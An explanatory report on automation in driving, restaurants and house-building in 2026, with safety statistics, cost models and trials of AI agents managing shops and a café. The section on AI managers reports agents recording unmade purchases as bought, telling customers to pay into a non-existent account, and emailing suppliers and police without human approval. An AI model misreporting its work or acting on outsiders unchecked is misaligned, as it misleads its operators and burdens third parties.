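Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city, so the total is the sum of Bloomberg's estimates. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces these estimates, which put more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, and a few dozen each in Denver and San Antonio. Waymo's California cars gave at most about 24 rides a day each in September. If its other cars were equally busy, the whole fleet would have given at most about 600,000 rides a week. That daily rate is less than a tenth of what Waymo had planned for 2020.

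On that estimate, Waymo's rides grew about 2.4-fold in the 17 months after April 2025, compared with 25-fold in the two years before. Hubbard found that rides in California were 50% higher in September than a year earlier, but 3% lower in the third quarter than in the second. Waymo had stopped using motorways for more than two months, until the end of July.

Tesla's newer service began in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and an employee in each. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that its driverless mileage rose from 380,000 in late July 2026 to over a million by 3 September. On 2 December the company announced that it had passed ten million "autonomous miles", but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that Tesla had not made clear whether this included miles with a supervisor on board. If the total excludes those miles,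 Tesla's cars must have averaged roughly 840,000 miles a week after mid-October, 50% more than in their best week before then.

Musk declared in October that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", after Tesla's cars covered 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in a week, compared with Waymo's weekly average of about 406,000 there. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that the Waymo figure was for April to June, and that Waymo was averaging 3.9 million miles a week nationwide, about seven times as many as Tesla.

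Driverless lorries are much rarer than driverless taxis. Aurora, a US company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the lorry's manufacturer, although the observer did not drive. Motorways have no pedestrians and few junctions, so traffic there is easier to predict. But a loaded lorry takes much longer to stop than a car, so its sensors have to identify hazards from farther away.

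### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Fatal crashes matter most, but they are so rare that a company can run self-driving cars for years without learning much about their death rate. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock worked out the consequences in *Driving to safety* (2016). Schneier cites their paper in *AI vs. Human Drivers* as an argument for using other measures besides direct comparisons with people.

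Let *r* be the human death rate per mile. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous as a human driver, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the car is safer, we need a distance so long that a car no better than a person would have only a 5% chance of covering it without a death:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3 / *r*.

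American drivers are involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet, at 3.9 million miles a week, would take about 16 months.

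By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver and had been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human death rate also includes crashes involving blameless drivers, so a fair comparison has to count this one. One death raises the distance needed to show that the cars are no more deadly than human drivers from 275 million to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take nearly 100 deaths, or almost nine billion miles if they were as dangerous as human drivers.

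The human rate also varies widely by place. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) describes a study by the company of the 50 largest US urban areas. On ordinary streets, drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. A national average overstates the danger in Boston and understates it in Memphis, each by a factor of about three. Proving that a self-driving car is safer than Boston's drivers would therefore take roughly three times as many miles as proving it safer than the national average.

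Waymo acknowledges that it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless vehicle safety, told The New Republic that it would need a billion miles.

### Comparisons with human drivers

Less severe crashes already happen often enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates have about 21 crashes that cause serious injury or death per 100 million miles, roughly 20 times the national death rate. Over the distance Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026, human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes, while Waymo's cars had about three.

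| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. The researchers take Waymo's crashes from federally required reports and count every one in which the car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police records in the same counties. The researchers leave out motorways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. People do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers also raise the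 human injury figure to compensate.

Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

Waymo has one of its largest advantages over human drivers in collisions between vehicles at junctions, which include crashes during left turns like the one Levy and Murnane described. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes of this type where human drivers would have had 404. In rear-end collisions, they had 88 where human drivers would have had 169. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead but can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

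The newest peer-reviewed study, accepted by *Traffic Injury Prevention* in July 2026, also matches Waymo and human driving by hour and day of the week. Human crash rates rise sharply after midnight, and the share of driving done overnight is about four times as large for Waymo as for people. Awan reports that across 127 million miles, Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes than people would have had at the same places and times, with 189 of the avoided crashes falling between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

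Waymo has a commercial interest in these results, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, published an independent check in July. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of 736 crashes involving level 4 vehicles between 2021 and 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not been covered in expensive sensors, and excluded 78% as too minor. Of the remaining crashes, 64 involved Waymo's cars, which had driven about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

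Waymo's estimated safety advantage depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's figure gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most and adjusts for unreported crashes, whereas Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urban area without that adjustment. Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco is 90% lower than the human rate on the first method and 76% lower on the second, so the advantage is large on either method, though its exact size is uncertain.

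### Objections to the safety figures

Critics object that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and that Waymo's cars are newer than most. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addressed the second objection in a study of insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than recent models driven by humans. No comparable figures exist for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

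Many of Waymo's cars are also empty, which must lower the injury figures somewhat. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 cars in the crashes they studied had nobody inside. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which they deployed fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

Anyone can download Waymo's crash reports and mileage, although some critics have argued that the public cannot see the raw data. Timothy B. Lee, whose newsletter regularly checks how Waymo classifies its crashes, said in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* that nothing obvious was missing. Researchers at Hunter College in New York argued that Waymo caused more deaths and injuries per mile than the city's taxis and other hired cars. Nessen (2026) reported their analysis in July, and within three weeks they retracted it because of discrepancies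 in the city's data.

The strongest objection is that the results apply only to Waymo. No other company publishes enough mileage to calculate its crash rate, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes the lack of a common measure as a source of public distrust. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that files reports, but it cannot show how often their cars crash.

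Driverless systems can differ greatly in safety. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, a free level 4 system that anyone can install, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. They estimated that it would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average driver. It passed on only six of the 14 driving skills they examined. Waymo's record shows that a machine can drive more safely than people on city streets, but other companies' cars have to be judged on their own records.

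### Driving and a driver's job

Even a perfect driving system would not do everything a driver does. A lorry driver inspects the vehicle before setting off, secures the load, refuels, deals with paperwork at the warehouse and sometimes unloads. If a tyre bursts, the driver puts out warning triangles and calls for help. A taxi driver lifts suitcases, helps a frail passenger to the door, notices a forgotten phone and cleans up when someone is sick.

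Robotaxi companies have moved this work to depot staff and field crews. One depot worker can look after many cars, so each ride takes less labour. Passengers do some of the work themselves, which is easy for most but can rule out a ride for someone who needs help getting in.

Haulage firms could divide the work in a similar way. A driverless lorry could cover the motorway between two depots, and human drivers could take the trailer through town at either end. This would automate most of the miles on a long route but leave much of the lorry driver's job to people. It would also fall short of the milestone that AI researchers in 2016 expected by 2027, because their forecast was for the whole occupation.

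### What limits expansion

Sensors used to be the main expense, but they have become much cheaper. The New Republic reports that the price of a lidar sensor in China has fallen from over $50,000 to as little as $200 in a decade, and that the sensors and other driving hardware on Waymo's newest vehicle cost an estimated $20,000. Spread over five years at 24 rides a day, that comes to less than 50 cents a ride.

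The rest of the cost depends heavily on how busy the cars are. In the third quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the second, so the company pays for about 1.9 miles of driving for each mile with a passenger. Taxi drivers also cruise without passengers. Hubbard suggests that Waymo's share may have risen because the fleet grew faster than demand, or because cars were preparing for service in new areas. Alphabet does not report Waymo's profits separately, so outsiders can't tell whether its rides are cost-competitive with a human driver's. Pony.ai has reported that its newest vehicles cover their costs in Guangzhou, where sensors are cheap but drivers' wages are also low.

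Weather restricts where the cars can go. The cities in Waymo's safety data get almost no snow. Earlier in 2026 Waymo suspended its service in San Antonio after floodwater swept one of its cars off course. Denver, where Waymo opened to the public in September, is an early test of how its cars handle regular snow.

Waymo also maps an area in detail before it offers rides there, and then has to keep the maps up to date. Quartz (2026) lists the restriction to mapped urban roads among the limits of the safety data. Mapping has not prevented rapid growth. In late October Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). But mapping makes thinly populated places less attractive, because a road costs the same to map whether ten people a day or ten thousand want a ride along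 it. Tesla depends less on detailed maps and can open a new area quickly, but it needs enough cars to serve a large one. Lambert's *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (2026) reports that Tesla had 34 cars to cover its enlarged zone in Houston.

The law differs from state to state. Texas and Florida impose few restrictions, which is why most of Tesla's robotaxis are there. California requires permits, and in August its regulator approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties. In New York, Mayor Zohran Mamdani let Waymo's testing permit expire, and Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow driverless taxis outside the city. Some of the opposition came from concern for taxi drivers' jobs, so better safety figures alone may not change the outcome.

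Driverless cars remain a tiny part of traffic. At 3.9 million miles a week, Waymo would cover about 200 million miles a year, while Americans drive more than three trillion. The consultancy S&P Global Mobility forecast in 2025 that autonomous vehicles would make up 0.5% of the US market for cars and light trucks by 2035, or around 85,000 vehicles. That would be more than 15 times as many as Waymo and Tesla now operate together.

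## Running a restaurant

Restaurant owners can rearrange their kitchens and menus to suit machines. But a small staff shares many different tasks and switches between them several times an hour, while most kitchen machines do only one.

| Task | What machines do in 2026 | Usual setting | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking orders | Take orders by touchscreen, app or speech | Fast-food chains | Correct misheard orders and help customers who get stuck |
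| Preparing food | Wash, peel, slice and portion | Factories that supply many restaurants | Unpack, trim and load ingredients |
| Cooking | Fry, boil noodles and stir-fry in heated drums | Kitchens with short menus | Cook dishes that vary from order to order |
| Assembling | Drop measured ingredients into bowls or trays | Salad chains and meal factories | Add delicate items, wrap and pack |
| Serving | Carry trays to tables and meals along pavements | Level floors and wide pavements | Set down plates, answer questions and clear tables |
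| Cleaning | Wash dishes and scrub floors | Most kitchens, for dishwashers | Scrape plates and clean the equipment |
| Buying stock | Forecast demand and suggest orders | Large chains | Approve orders and check deliveries |
| Scheduling | Draw up rotas from sales forecasts | Large chains | Cover absences and settle disputes |
| Handling complaints | Answer messages and issue refunds | Delivery apps | Deal with diners in the room |

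### Taking orders

Touchscreen ordering has spread widely because customers enter their own orders and the restaurant needs only a screen linked to the till. Voice ordering is harder to automate. At a drive-through, software has to transcribe speech over the noise of engines and passengers, match it to items, sizes and changes such as "no pickles", read the order back and send it to the kitchen.

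In June 2021, McDonald's was testing voice ordering at ten restaurants in Chicago. Its chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, said the system got about 85% of orders right and staff had to step in on about a fifth of them. IBM took over the technology later that year, and McDonald's extended the test to more than 100 restaurants before ending it in July 2024. If a drive-through takes an order a minute and a fifth of the orders need help, an employee has to step in about every five minutes, so the restaurant still needs that person on shift, even if they can pack bags in between.

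Presto Automation, which sold similar systems to other chains, disclosed in 2023 that off-site workers, some in the Philippines, helped with more than 70% of orders. Waymo's cars in California, by comparison, stop for remote assistance about four times in every 100 rides.

Newer language models handle unusual wording better, and other chains have gone further than McDonald's did with IBM. Wendy's planned to have a system built with Google in at least 500 restaurants by the end of 2025. Taco Bell had voice ordering at more than 500 drive-throughs by August 2025. One customer had ordered 18,000 cups of water to get through to a human. Taco Bell's technology chief told the Wall Street Journal that month that people might still do better at busy restaurants with long queues.

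### Bowls, pizzas and trays

Spyce, a company founded in 2015, started by building a restaurant around robotic woks. The salad chain Sweetgreen bought the company in 2021 for about $70 million and had its engineers develop the Infinite Kitchen, which assembles meals instead of cooking them. A conveyor carries each bowl under a row of tubes that release measured amounts of leaves, grains and toppings. Staff still chop and cook the ingredients, load the tubes and finish the bowls.

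In November 2025, with the machine in just over 20 of its 270 restaurants, Sweetgreen agreed to sell Spyce to Wonder, a food hall and delivery company. Restaurant Business puts the price at $186.4 million, including $86.4 million in Wonder shares. Sweetgreen needed the money. Verdict Foodservice reports that sales at its established restaurants had fallen 9.5% in a year and that its quarterly loss had grown to $36.1 million. According to Restaurant Dive, it had also cut 10% of its head-office roles and dropped its fries, which were popular but complicated to make.

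Sweetgreen stopped developing the machines but still uses them, and it can buy them at cost plus about 5%. With 270 restaurants, the chain was probably too small to pay for its own robotics company.

Wonder plans to install 50 to 100 bowl-making robots in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *Wonder’s Robot Cooks Circles Around Every Human on the Line* (2026). One robot can make 500 bowls an hour, while a worker makes 30 to 45, so at full speed it matches 11 to 17 workers. But a restaurant that sells 500 bowls a day would need only an hour of the robot's time at that speed. Wonder can keep it busier because each of its kitchens combines orders from several restaurant brands.

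Zume, a Californian pizza company, automated work that made up only a small part of its costs. Its robots spread the sauce and loaded the oven, people added the toppings, and ovens in the delivery vans finished the baking on the way to the customer. SoftBank invested $375 million in 2018. Melted cheese reportedly slid about when the vans moved. Zume also still had to pay for vans, drivers, ingredients and advertising in a market full of cheap pizza. It stopped making pizza in January 2020, turned to packaging and closed in 2023.

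Assembly robots have been used more steadily in factories that make ready meals than in restaurants. For a long time, robots were uneconomic in these factories because production switches between many recipes with different ingredients. PYMNTS's *Robot Arms Finally Crack the Meal Assembly Line* (2026) describes arms from Chef Robotics that now use AI to fill trays there. A factory can run one recipe for hours, whereas consecutive customers in a restaurant may each want something different.

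### Restaurants built around their machines

Some of the most complete automation is in China, in outlets that sell very few products. In August 2026, a coffee brand owned by the retailer JD.com opened a 24-hour shop without serving staff in Beijing. *JD.com launches 24-hour unmanned coffee shop in Beijing* (Zhang, 2026) reports that customers order at a kiosk or in an app and that a drink can be ready in 20 to 30 seconds. In one hour before its opening, the shop made 202 cups, or one every 18 seconds, because the line handles seven or eight drinks at once. Conventional automatic machinery brews the coffee, and a humanoid robot in the window moves the finished cups into a collection cabinet.

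A noodle restaurant in another part of Beijing began a trial the same week. Flour and water go into a machine, and a robot brings the bowl to the table just over three minutes later, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing's robot noodle restaurant begins trial* (2026). Noodles suit machines because the dough is uniform and the cooking time hardly varies. In 2018, the hotpot chain Haidilao opened a restaurant in Beijing where robot arms fetch plates of raw food from a cold store and diners cook the food themselves at the table.

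Europe has a few similar places. At Robyn's, at Leipzig's main station, a robot from the company goodBytz cooks the meals (Jendrischik, 2026, *Erstes Roboter-Restaurant in Deutschland*). A station has a stream of customers in a hurry, which helps to keep an expensive machine busy. The Leipzig restaurant and the Beijing outlets are too new to show whether they can make money once the novelty wears off.

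Humanoid robots might one day work in unmodified kitchens. *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) describes a video of one making a burger and then tidying up. The video ran at up to four times normal speed.

### What a frying robot has to save

Flippy, the frying arm from Miso Robotics, is a convenient example for a cost comparison because restaurants rent it for a monthly fee that covers the machine and its maintenance. At the $5,000 a month that Miso's chief executive gives, the fee is $60,000 a year. QSRweb's *Miso Robotics*, a supplier listing, says that the robot reduces labour at the fry station by 89%. Suppose that a worker costs $20 an hour, including taxes and benefits, and that the restaurant opens every day. Then

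yearly gain = share of the work saved × $20 × hours of frying work a day × 365 − $60,000.

"Hours of frying work" means hours for which the restaurant would otherwise pay someone to do nothing but fry.

| Kitchen | Frying work a day | Share saved | Wages saved | Gain after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open all night, simple menu | 24 hours | 89% | $156,000 | $96,000 |
| Busy, simple menu | 16 hours | 89% | $104,000 | $44,000 |
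| Quiet, simple menu | 6 hours | 89% | $39,000 | −$21,000 |
| Busy, varied menu | 16 hours | 45% | $53,000 | −$7,000 |

The robot pays for itself at a little over nine hours of frying work a day. It loses money in the quiet kitchen because the fee is the same however little it fries. The last kitchen has plenty of frying, but half of it is food the robot cannot handle, such as hand-battered fish, so a cook has to stay at the station. Miso's machine can fry and portion more than 40 items, according to Fortune (2026), which is ample for a burger chain but does not help with dishes that need shaping or coating by hand.

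Even the $39,000 saving for the quiet kitchen may be too high. In a small restaurant, one cook often runs both the fryer and the grill, so if a robot takes over the frying, the owner still pays that cook for the whole shift. But the example also leaves out savings from less waste and fewer injuries, which Miso includes in its estimate of up to $82,000 a year per restaurant.

The fee is uncertain. Sacra's *Scaling Miso's National Robot Rollout*, which draws on a 2022 interview, gives about $3,000 a month. In a paid advertisement, Miso Robotics values 100,000 possible sites at $4 billion a year, or $40,000 each. At $40,000 a year, the robot would break even at about six hours of frying work a day.

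But Miso Robotics spent $2.77 in 2025 to supply each dollar's worth of product, and it would have to charge about $166,000 a year to cover that. At that price, even the kitchen that fries all night would lose money on the robot. Miso made a net loss of $19.5 million that year. More customers would spread its costs further, but it has to find them among restaurants that fry the same few things for most of the day.

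### AI agents as managers

Buying stock, setting prices and hiring staff don't require a robot, so an AI agent could in principle manage a restaurant whose cooks and waiters are all human. The best-known tests of AI management come from Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents behave when they control real businesses. Its first test, Project Vend, began in 2025 with a fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, a version of Claude, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people filled the shelves.

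The agent lost money. Anthropic reports that it ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, it said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

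A second phase used newer models and better tools, including a stock system that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to follow a procedure and check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The agents also nearly agreed to a contract fixing the price of onions for a later date, a type of contract that US law has banned since 1958.

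Andon Labs then tried larger businesses. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, which opened in April 2026. By September the balance had fallen to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Some of the $40,000 difference presumably paid for fittings and stock. The stock was part of the problem, and The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes many candles, four copies of a book about mushrooms and no price tags.

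Luna had also written an attendance policy and then lost track of it while an employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna recommended firing the employee only after Andon Labs told it to search its records for its own rules. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

The test closest to a restaurant is a café in Stockholm, where human baristas work under Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona obtained the food permit, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired the staff. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, or roughly $330 a day. By 11 May, less than $5,000 remained from a budget of over $21,000, although Brooks (2026), a reporter for the Associated Press, notes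 that much of the money was spent on setup.

*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the boom was over by November. The café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. Ten purchases at $10 each would not pay one barista for a full shift, so the café would lose money even if the AI were free.

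Mona's typical mistakes concerned stock. It ordered 6,000 napkins, and on some days it missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs blames the limited amount of text the model can process at once. When earlier orders drop out of that text, the agent no longer has them in front of it. A conventional stock system would prevent many such errors, as it did in Project Vend, but not all, since Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove.

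These mistakes also caused trouble for other people. Willison (2026) objects that suppliers received emails headed "EMERGENCY" asking them to cancel orders, and that the police had to review a sketch for outdoor seating from an AI agent that had never seen the street. He argues that a person should approve any action that affects outsiders.

In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubts that people could do much better than AI at running a vending machine and says AI might be two years from running something like Walmart. Andon Labs now offers its software to other businesses, so he has a commercial interest in such forecasts. But in his own demonstration, an agent that took orders from about 25 journalists recorded goods as bought when they were not, then ordered everything the night before the event.

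None of these tests compared the AI with a human manager running a similar shop, and many new cafés fail under human owners. Luna also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was no longer among Anthropic's strongest models by the summer. The losses therefore don't show how well the best current models would manage a café with an ordinary menu and regular customers.

### Whether diners want human service

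Many people expect restaurants to keep their staff because diners pay for hospitality as well as food. This argument is most plausible for waiters in restaurants where people go to spend an evening. It applies much less to cooks, since most diners never see who cooks their food.

Fast-food customers have mostly accepted machines that save them time. The burger chain Shake Shack said in early 2024 that kiosks had become its largest ordering channel. At Luna's shop, the machine was slower than the person it replaced. SFGate's reporter had to buy a drink by telephone while a clerk stood at the counter, and Luna misheard the brand name "Olipop" as "lollipop". The reporter complained that buying from the clerk would have been easier, not that the shop lacked human warmth.

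Delivery kitchens have no dining room, so there is no table service to automate. Their record has been mixed, for reasons that have little to do with robots. Wendy's announced in 2021 that it would open 700 of them with a partner, Reef, but later abandoned most of the plan. Customers still pay for delivery, and a courier's time can cost more than the labour in the meal.

Serve Robotics, a US company, is trying to reduce that cost with robots that carry meals along the pavement. It had about 2,050 of them in 44 cities at the end of March 2026, according to Kataria (2026) in *Serve Robotics’ revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million*. Its revenue for the quarter was $3 million, nearly seven times as much as a year earlier, but only about $16 a day per robot.

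## Building a house

A builder makes each house in a new place, unlike a restaurant, which cooks the same dishes in the same kitchen every day. Plots differ in size, slope and soil, and in where the water and power connections are. The crew works outdoors, often standing on floors it has only just built. In *Labor Productivity in Construction*, Potter (2025) estimates that building an American house takes about 86.5 hours of work per 100 square feet. At that rate, a house of 2,650 square feet takes about 2,300 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

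Building a house takes several trades that depend on each other. Electricians can't run cables until carpenters have put up the frame, and nobody should cover the cables until an inspector has seen them. The materials are heavy and slightly irregular. Timber warps, and a robot that nails a bent stud into place leaves an uneven wall for whoever fits the kitchen.

Building mistakes can also stay hidden, as when a badly joined pipe leaks inside a wall for years before a stain appears. In a restaurant, a diner notices an undercooked chip at once. Someone therefore has to check a building robot's work before it is covered up, which offsets some of the labour the robot saves.

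### The stages of the work

*Cost of Constructing a Home-2024* (Lynch, 2025) reports a survey by the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), a US trade body. The shares below include materials and subcontractors as well as the builder's own labour. Only 41 builders gave usable answers, so the figures are approximate.

| Stage | Share of construction cost | Machines in 2026 | What people still do |
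|---|---|---|---|
| Design, permits and fees | 7.6% | Software that drafts plans and checks them against building rules | Approve plans and settle disputes |
| Foundations | 10.5% | Self-driving earthmovers and layout printers | Build moulds and pour concrete |
| Frame | 16.6% | Wall printers and block-laying robots | Build most frames and roofs |
| Exterior finishes | 13.4% | Bricklaying robots | Fit roofing, windows and doors |
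| Pipes, wiring, heating and cooling | 19.2% | Ceiling-drilling robots | Nearly everything |
| Interior finishes | 24.1% | Drywall-finishing and painting robots | Hang boards, lay floors and fit kitchens |
| Landscaping, driveway, cleaning up and other work | 8.6% | Few | Nearly everything |

Software already does some of the desk work. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, California arranged for the city and county to use a program from the Australian company Archistar that checks house plans against local rules. Permit fees and design make up only about 3% of construction cost, so faster approval mainly saves builders time.

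Digging is the building work most similar to driving. An excavator has a few controls and its own engine, and an error of a centimetre or two in a trench rarely matters. In *Autonomous equipment tech firm Gravis Robotics raises $200M*, Thibault (2026) describes a Swiss company, backed by SoftBank, that converts ordinary heavy machines into autonomous ones. Trials of driverless pavers and rollers have gone better than most other construction pilots, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry*. But one house needs only a few days of digging, so such machines will probably earn more on roads and large estates.

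Layout printers are small wheeled robots that drive across a concrete floor and print lines showing where the walls and pipes will go. They replace the slow job of marking these lines by hand using tape measures and chalk, and they are most useful on the big floors of hospitals and offices. *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) reports that small machines for repetitive tasks have succeeded most so far, and layout printers fit this pattern.

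### Bricklaying robots

Potter recounts in *Where are the robotic bricklayers?* that inventors demonstrated mechanical bricklayers in the early 1900s and again in the 1960s, but that none of the machines sold. Robot arms that could locate a brick and its place in the wall followed in the late 1980s.

Hadrian X, made by the Australian company FBR, is a lorry with a long boom that places blocks and glues them together. Early estimates put its speed at about 1,000 bricks an hour, according to Designing Buildings' *Hadrian X*. On its first commercial building, in 2020, the robot averaged 174 blocks an hour, as The Market Online reported. FBR later gave an average of over 240 for an outdoor structure, and FBR (2024) reported 330 in a factory test with 751 American blocks. A standard American block covers about as much wall as six bricks, so the robot has arguably reached the speed first estimated.

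Despite that speed, Hadrian X is not widely used. According to The Robot Report's *Hadrian X bricklaying robot builds first homes in demo program*, in 2024 the robot completed the first five homes of a demonstration programme, under an agreement for up to ten. At 330 blocks an hour, it would finish the 751-block test structure in under two and a half hours, so laying blocks faster would hardly shorten a project that lasts months.

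The Amsterdam company Monumental uses smaller machines. *How Monumental taught robots to think like masons* (Mereu, 2026) describes a team in which one robot lays bricks and mortar while two others bring supplies. Sensors around the site track their positions. Mortar sometimes behaves like a solid and sometimes like a liquid, so the nozzle keeps adjusting its vibration and flow.

Monumental sells finished walls instead of robots. Its early machines could not build corners, so the company paid masons to build them and absorbed the cost. The robots now build corners and leave gaps for windows, but they still stop for a mason to fit each lintel, the beam over an opening. Monumental has more than 150 robots and has worked on over 100 homes, or roughly two homes for each team of three robots, though many of the robots may be new.

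A third robot, WLTR, has laid up to 60 square metres of wall a day at a test site near Paris. InternetUA's *У Франції розробили робота-муляра, здатного звести 60 квадратних метрів стіни за день* (2026) gives the company's figures of 12 robots at work in Europe and 55,000 square metres laid. At 60 square metres a day, 12 robots would lay that much in about 76 days, but the first prototype appeared in 2021. Some of the 12 are presumably recent, but the low total suggests that they spend much of their time idle, moving between sites or working below top speed.

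These machines suit the Netherlands and Britain, where brick houses are common. In the US, 94% of the single-family homes completed in 2024 had wood frames and 5% had concrete frames, according to NAHB's *Wood-Framed Home Share Increased in 2024*. Brick on American homes is often only an outer layer over a wood frame.

### Printed walls

A 3D printer for houses builds walls in layers by squeezing out a thick bead of cement-based material. The printed shell has no roof, windows, pipes or wires, so printing accounts for only part of the time and cost of building a house.

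Early publicity blurred this distinction. Fortune (2018) reported that the Texan company ICON had built a 350-square-foot prototype and said it could produce a single-storey home in 48 hours for $10,000 or less. ICON has since completed more than 245 homes and other structures, and now makes narrower claims about its costs.

ICON (2026) announced Titan, a printer for multi-storey buildings, designed to produce walls for about $20 a square foot, potentially 40% below the usual cost. ICON says in a footnote that these figures are targets from its own modelling. It expects to deliver the first printers in early 2027. Each will cost about $899,000, excluding materials, building designs and software fees, according to The Real Deal's *Icon opens 3D home printing tech to outside builders* (2026).

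Archcod reports that the Titan printer needs two operators and can print a home in under seven days. In 2022, the earlier Vulcan printer took three weeks to print a home of similar size. The faster printing saves the builder two weeks if the roofers and electricians can also come two weeks sooner.

### Pipes, wiring and finishes

The most expensive stages use the fewest machines. Pipes, wiring, heating, cooling and interior finishes make up 43% of construction cost. An electrician threads cable through holes in the frame, works around the plumber's pipes and makes connections in hard-to-see corners. Robots can drill holes in ceilings for pipes and cables, but McKinsey notes that builders have not yet adopted them widely.

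Finishing a wall is easier for a machine because the surface is large and flat. Okibo makes robots that finish drywall (plasterboard) and paint it, according to GAAR's *AI Is Getting Physical in the New Construction Space*. People still have to hang the boards. Small rooms and stairs also make a house less suitable for these robots than an office block with long corridors.

### How much of the cost a machine can remove

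A machine can reduce only the part of the cost that it affects:

saving on the house = that part's share of the cost × reduction in that part.

If walls account for 15% of the cost of building a house, a machine that halves the cost of the walls would cut the construction cost by 7.5%. That is about $32,000 on the average construction cost of $428,215 in NAHB's survey. Construction makes up only 64.4% of the sale price, so a buyer would pay at most 4.8% less for the house and its land. Even if the walls were free, the construction cost would fall by only 15%.

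| What a machine halves | Share of construction cost | Saving on construction |
|---|---|---|
| Painting | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Drywall | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Outer wall finish, including brick | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Wiring | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| All labour | About 50% | About 25% |

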